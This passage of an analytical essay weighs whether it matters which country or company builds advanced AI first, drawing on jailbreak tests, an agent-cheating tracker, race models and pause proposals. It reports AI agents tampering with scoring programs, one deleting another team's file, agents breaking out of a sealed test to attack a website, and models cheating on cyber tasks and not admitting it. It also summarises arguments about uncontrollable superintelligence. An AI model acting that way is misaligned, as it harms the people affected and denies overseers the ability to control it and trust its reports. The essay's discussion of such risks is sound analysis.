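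CAISI had a stake in the results. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The test conditions may also have favoured the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the companies' services, which would leave out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so it is unclear to what extent those models were also tested without filters.

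Still, researchers outside government had found a similar gap. Fortune (2025) reported that a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's original R1, which blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 per cent of the time. These figures show that developers' safeguards have differed widely, but they don't show how large the gap is now, because developers have since replaced all these models.

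More recent figures come from the security startup Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design: 25 scenarios across 11 simulated workplaces and other environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent, which was supposed to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. Some of the results were:

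| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, so the developer seems to matter. But two of Google's models are almost 55 points apart, while the lowest scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about seven points of each other. Part of Google's gap is probably because one of the two is an older model from Flash, its line of faster, cheaper models. Even so, models from one developer can differ at least as much as models from rivals.

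Small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored the same as Fable 5.2. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

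A developer's record can change quickly too. In July 2026, less than five months before OpenAI's models ranked highest for honesty on these tasks, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same month, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. Someone who helps a company win because its current model behaves well is betting that its first transformative model will too.

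Protection against misuse may depend less on the first builder than on whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards. Leads are short, so a criminal refused by the best model can wait some months for a less careful developer to catch up. The first builder matters more for loss of control, because a mistake with the first superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Whether models share their makers' politics

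Developers could also influence the future through the views their models express to hundreds of millions of people. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models treat their own makers more favourably when asked about news stories that embarrass AI companies. On its scale, a score of 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company. Models from Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.15, a noticeable bias but far below the maximum. The same paper cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that the ideology of a model's creators partly explains how models differ on political topics.

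Other researchers have found much more agreement between models. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models from competing companies and countries judged political statements very similarly. When the researchers told the models that a Chinese person had written a text, every model agreed with it less, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek, even though it is a Chinese model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a survey that placed 96.3 per cent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political map.

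These findings can all be true, because models that learn from much of the same text may agree about politics in general and still differ where a developer or its government has interests to protect. CAISI found, for instance, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such differences between models to the text they learned from. But *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites work by Bladon and Bent showing that geopolitical bias arises to a significant degree in post-training, when a developer shapes how its model behaves. If so, a developer could choose at any time to make its models far more partisan than today's, and the similarity of current models is weak evidence that they would stay similar once more was at stake.

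For lock-in, though, the political views a model expresses matter less than whose orders it follows, because a model that gives liberal answers to a questionnaire could still run a dictator's surveillance system.

### If nobody can control it

The strongest reason to put D near zero is that the builder's intentions may have no effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust the numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence might likewise have goals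 that led to the intended behaviour only during training. They argue that it would be able to get what it wanted, that people would be in its way, and that there would be no second attempt. On this view, the outcome would be the same for a democrat or a dictator using anything like present methods.

The formula can accommodate this. Let c be the chance that a builder keeps control of its AI and g the chance of a good outcome if it does, and suppose that losing control always ends badly. Then

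D = c(A) × g(A) − c(B) × g(B)

Suppose a good outcome requires the builder to keep control of the AI, and that with control, a democracy would have an 80% chance of producing one and its rival 40%. If each has a 50% chance of keeping control, the democracy's overall chance of a good outcome is 20 percentage points higher. If each has only a 5% chance, the difference falls to 2 points, and if control is impossible it is zero. Care can also matter more than good intentions. A hasty democracy with a 20% chance of keeping control would have a 16% chance of a good outcome, while a careful rival with a 50% chance of keeping control would have a 20% chance.

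Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a plausible argument for a proof. They usually argue that AI trained on many tasks learns that power helps with all of them, and so comes to seek it everywhere. He answers that this assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. He agrees that models are unpredictable and that some could become destructive, but he thinks careful work can lower that risk.

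The cheating figures give this reply some support. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, so the behaviour of current models isn't fixed. But a drop in detected cheating could mean that a model has better goals, or only that it has learned what testers look for. Amodei warns that dangerous traits could stay hidden during testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

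His reply therefore holds only if methods that work on today's models also work on models much more capable than the people checking them, and nobody has been able to test that. If developers could reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and could show that changing its training changed those goals as intended, there would be good reason to think that c differs between builders. The leading developer would also have to use such methods and be willing to delay a model that fails.

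## Does trying to be first increase the danger?

A developer can more easily hold back a model that fails its safety tests when no competitor is close behind. The risk that extra racing adds (R in the formula) depends partly on how often competition makes developers skip such delays. It also depends on whether the race could start a war.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is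 enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worth more whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without provoking the follower to overtake. Its safety is therefore

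s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 with the same lead, or doubling the lead to 0.4 with the same enmity, raises safety to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. People can therefore cite the model in favour of either a bigger American lead or less hostility between the United States and China.

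The model is less useful to either group when a policy changes both the lead and enmity. For example, cutting off a rival's chips might lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but if it also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. Enmity also depends on what people believe about D, the difference between the chances of a good outcome under each builder. A government persuaded that a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny has a reason to risk a disaster to prevent that victory, so even a correct warning might make the race more dangerous.

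Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger. When enmity is 1 and each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Information can also increase the danger. Two teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would face only a 50 per cent chance of disaster. That counts against public leaderboards, although rivals also need to know something about each other before they can agree to slow down.

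These percentages are only illustrations. The model assumes that cutting safety always speeds up development, that one winner takes the whole prize, and that everyone knows how large the risks are. Real developers might underestimate the risks, which would increase the danger. They might also lose customers after a safety failure, which would give them a reason to be careful that the model leaves out.

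### Spending a lead on safety

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could use part of a lead of about two years to make AI safer. It might pause development for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself, or move much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. With a lead of only two months, he expects it to race ahead with no margin for safety, for fear that China would reach superintelligence first.

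Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would probably break down. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a country that secretly built some more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, the first to rebuild could have threatened the other with destruction. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would have the United States offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

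A lead improves safety only if the leader can slow down without being overtaken. American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, but the leading American companies are much closer to each other. If one of them stopped for six months, another American company would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. The country's lead is therefore of little use for safety unless the American companies slow down together, which would probably require a law or an agreement between them.

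### Whether a race defeats itself

Tegmark thinks even a long lead would be wasted. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the entente a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and that both will then cut corners.

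His alternative is to move as fast as possible on "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for specific purposes, and to prohibit AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. He would require numerical guarantees, as regulators do for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. He expects countries to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to coordinate them later. The plan therefore doesn't have to begin with a treaty, but a government will only hold back its own companies if it agrees that AGI would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks its engineers can manage the risk would still want to build AGI first.

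Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to avoid relying on that premise. They accept, for the sake of argument, racing advocates' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They then argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid that danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes China does. Secrecy would also work, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose it.

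Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. They also think the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. A country that avoided both war and loss of control would still have to stop the few people who control the AI from taking over at home.

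Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal only once American victory is clear has a serious problem. He wants to avoid a desperate Chinese attack, but China would have most to fear at that moment. It would also have to trust an American promise of non-interference just as the United States was about to become strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". His best answer is that China might build superintelligence even if the United States held back, so restraint could leave the United States in the same danger, but as the weaker side.

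Whether that answer works depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still race, because winning alone is the best result. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each government prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose a government values a safe victory at 1, mutual restraint at 0.7 and a disaster at 0. If it thinks a solo effort has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding safely, it prefers restraint. If it thinks the chance is 90 per cent, it will race even if its rival has stopped. Whether a government faces a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma can therefore depend on how confident it is that it could build the technology safely.

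Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles by satellite, so the United States and China might both think they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. They also don't think China is trying to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an all-out American effort could prompt China to start racing. Aschenbrenner would plan for a full Chinese effort anyway, because he expects the Chinese government to act once it understands what AGI would mean for its power.

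If both governments preferred restraint, they would still need ways to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more plausible in December 2024, when they wrote. Companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so inspectors would need to look for secret laboratories and also see how ordinary businesses use their computers.

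### Who gains from calling it a race

Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members think "superintelligence is inevitable", so their own company or country had better build it. That conclusion is convenient for anyone who already works at such a company. In his essay on the entente, he also says that industries from tobacco to oil have found creative arguments against regulation, though he doesn't examine AI companies' motives in detail.

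There is some reason to be suspicious of the race framing. The Trump administration has used it to justify removing what it considers unnecessary regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Fear of China can help an AI company resist rules, win public support for new data centres, or get restrictions on its foreign competitors. Anthropic uses the same rivalry to argue for tighter export controls, but it also asks for more regulation of itself.

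Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and the rivalry would continue even if everybody stopped calling it a race. The United States restricts China's supply of chips, Chinese companies copy American models, and both countries want military uses of AI. But the word "race" suggests a finish line, as Anthropic complains. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a sprint to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general lead in technology. A government can subsidise research and protect its companies' secrets without taking every available risk to reach superintelligence first.

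### Anthropic tries to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training its models if their capabilities far outstripped its ability to make them safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to what the race model predicts, and it happened at a company founded to be careful.

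*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes the new policy, which requires a delay only when Anthropic is ahead. If the company can't make a strong argument that it has contained a catastrophic risk, it must delay until it can, or until it has used up its lead. That turns Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead into company policy. With a two-month lead, the delay could last up to two months. In November 2026, it would have been very short, because OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model after about a week.

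By June, Anthropic had called for a way to slow or temporarily stop AI development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The measure would apply to its rivals too.

In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress straight away. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to teach anyone much about the risks, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from their failures, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and finally seeking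 an agreement with China, all without giving up the American lead.

Amodei's November essay distinguishes two strategies. One is rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, which he says is not his plan. The other is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to win over staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

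The distinction is real but harder to maintain in practice. Amodei admits that a company sets an example more effectively when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a reason to rush. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pursuing both superintelligence and better safety, and so encourages others to do both. The harm from this outweighs the benefit if the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes they are. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

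Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given how close the leading American companies are to each other.

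The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how much extra time these measures would provide. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
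|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But they suggest that whether a company stops using its best models for research matters far more than when it starts a training run.

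Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait but thinks Amodei is wrong about how much time safety needs. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

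In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. But by his own reasoning the competitors are dangerous too, so a company that stopped alone would have to hope that its example, or the alarm it caused, persuaded them to stop as well.

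### Would slowing down be a gift to China?

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called American labs' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

This objection is stronger for longer delays. If the American lead is about seven months, a delay of two to four weeks would use up between a fourteenth and a seventh of it. Five months would use up most of it, and several years would far exceed it, which is why Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably need China's agreement. I calculated these figures as if China would keep moving at full speed, but Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too if they had less to copy. Tighter export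 controls could also make up for some of the lost time, though China might take them as proof that the United States was still racing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

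In November Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the talks involved no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

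Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

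These talks are evidence that the two countries can agree on some things about AI while they compete. They are much weaker evidence that either would accept a slowdown. Neither country would fall behind by warning its rival about an accident or keeping an officer in charge of a drone strike. Aschenbrenner's prediction that treaties will fail is about agreements that a country could gain enormously by breaking, and the two governments haven't tried one of those. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but nothing they have announced so far would let either country check what the other is training.
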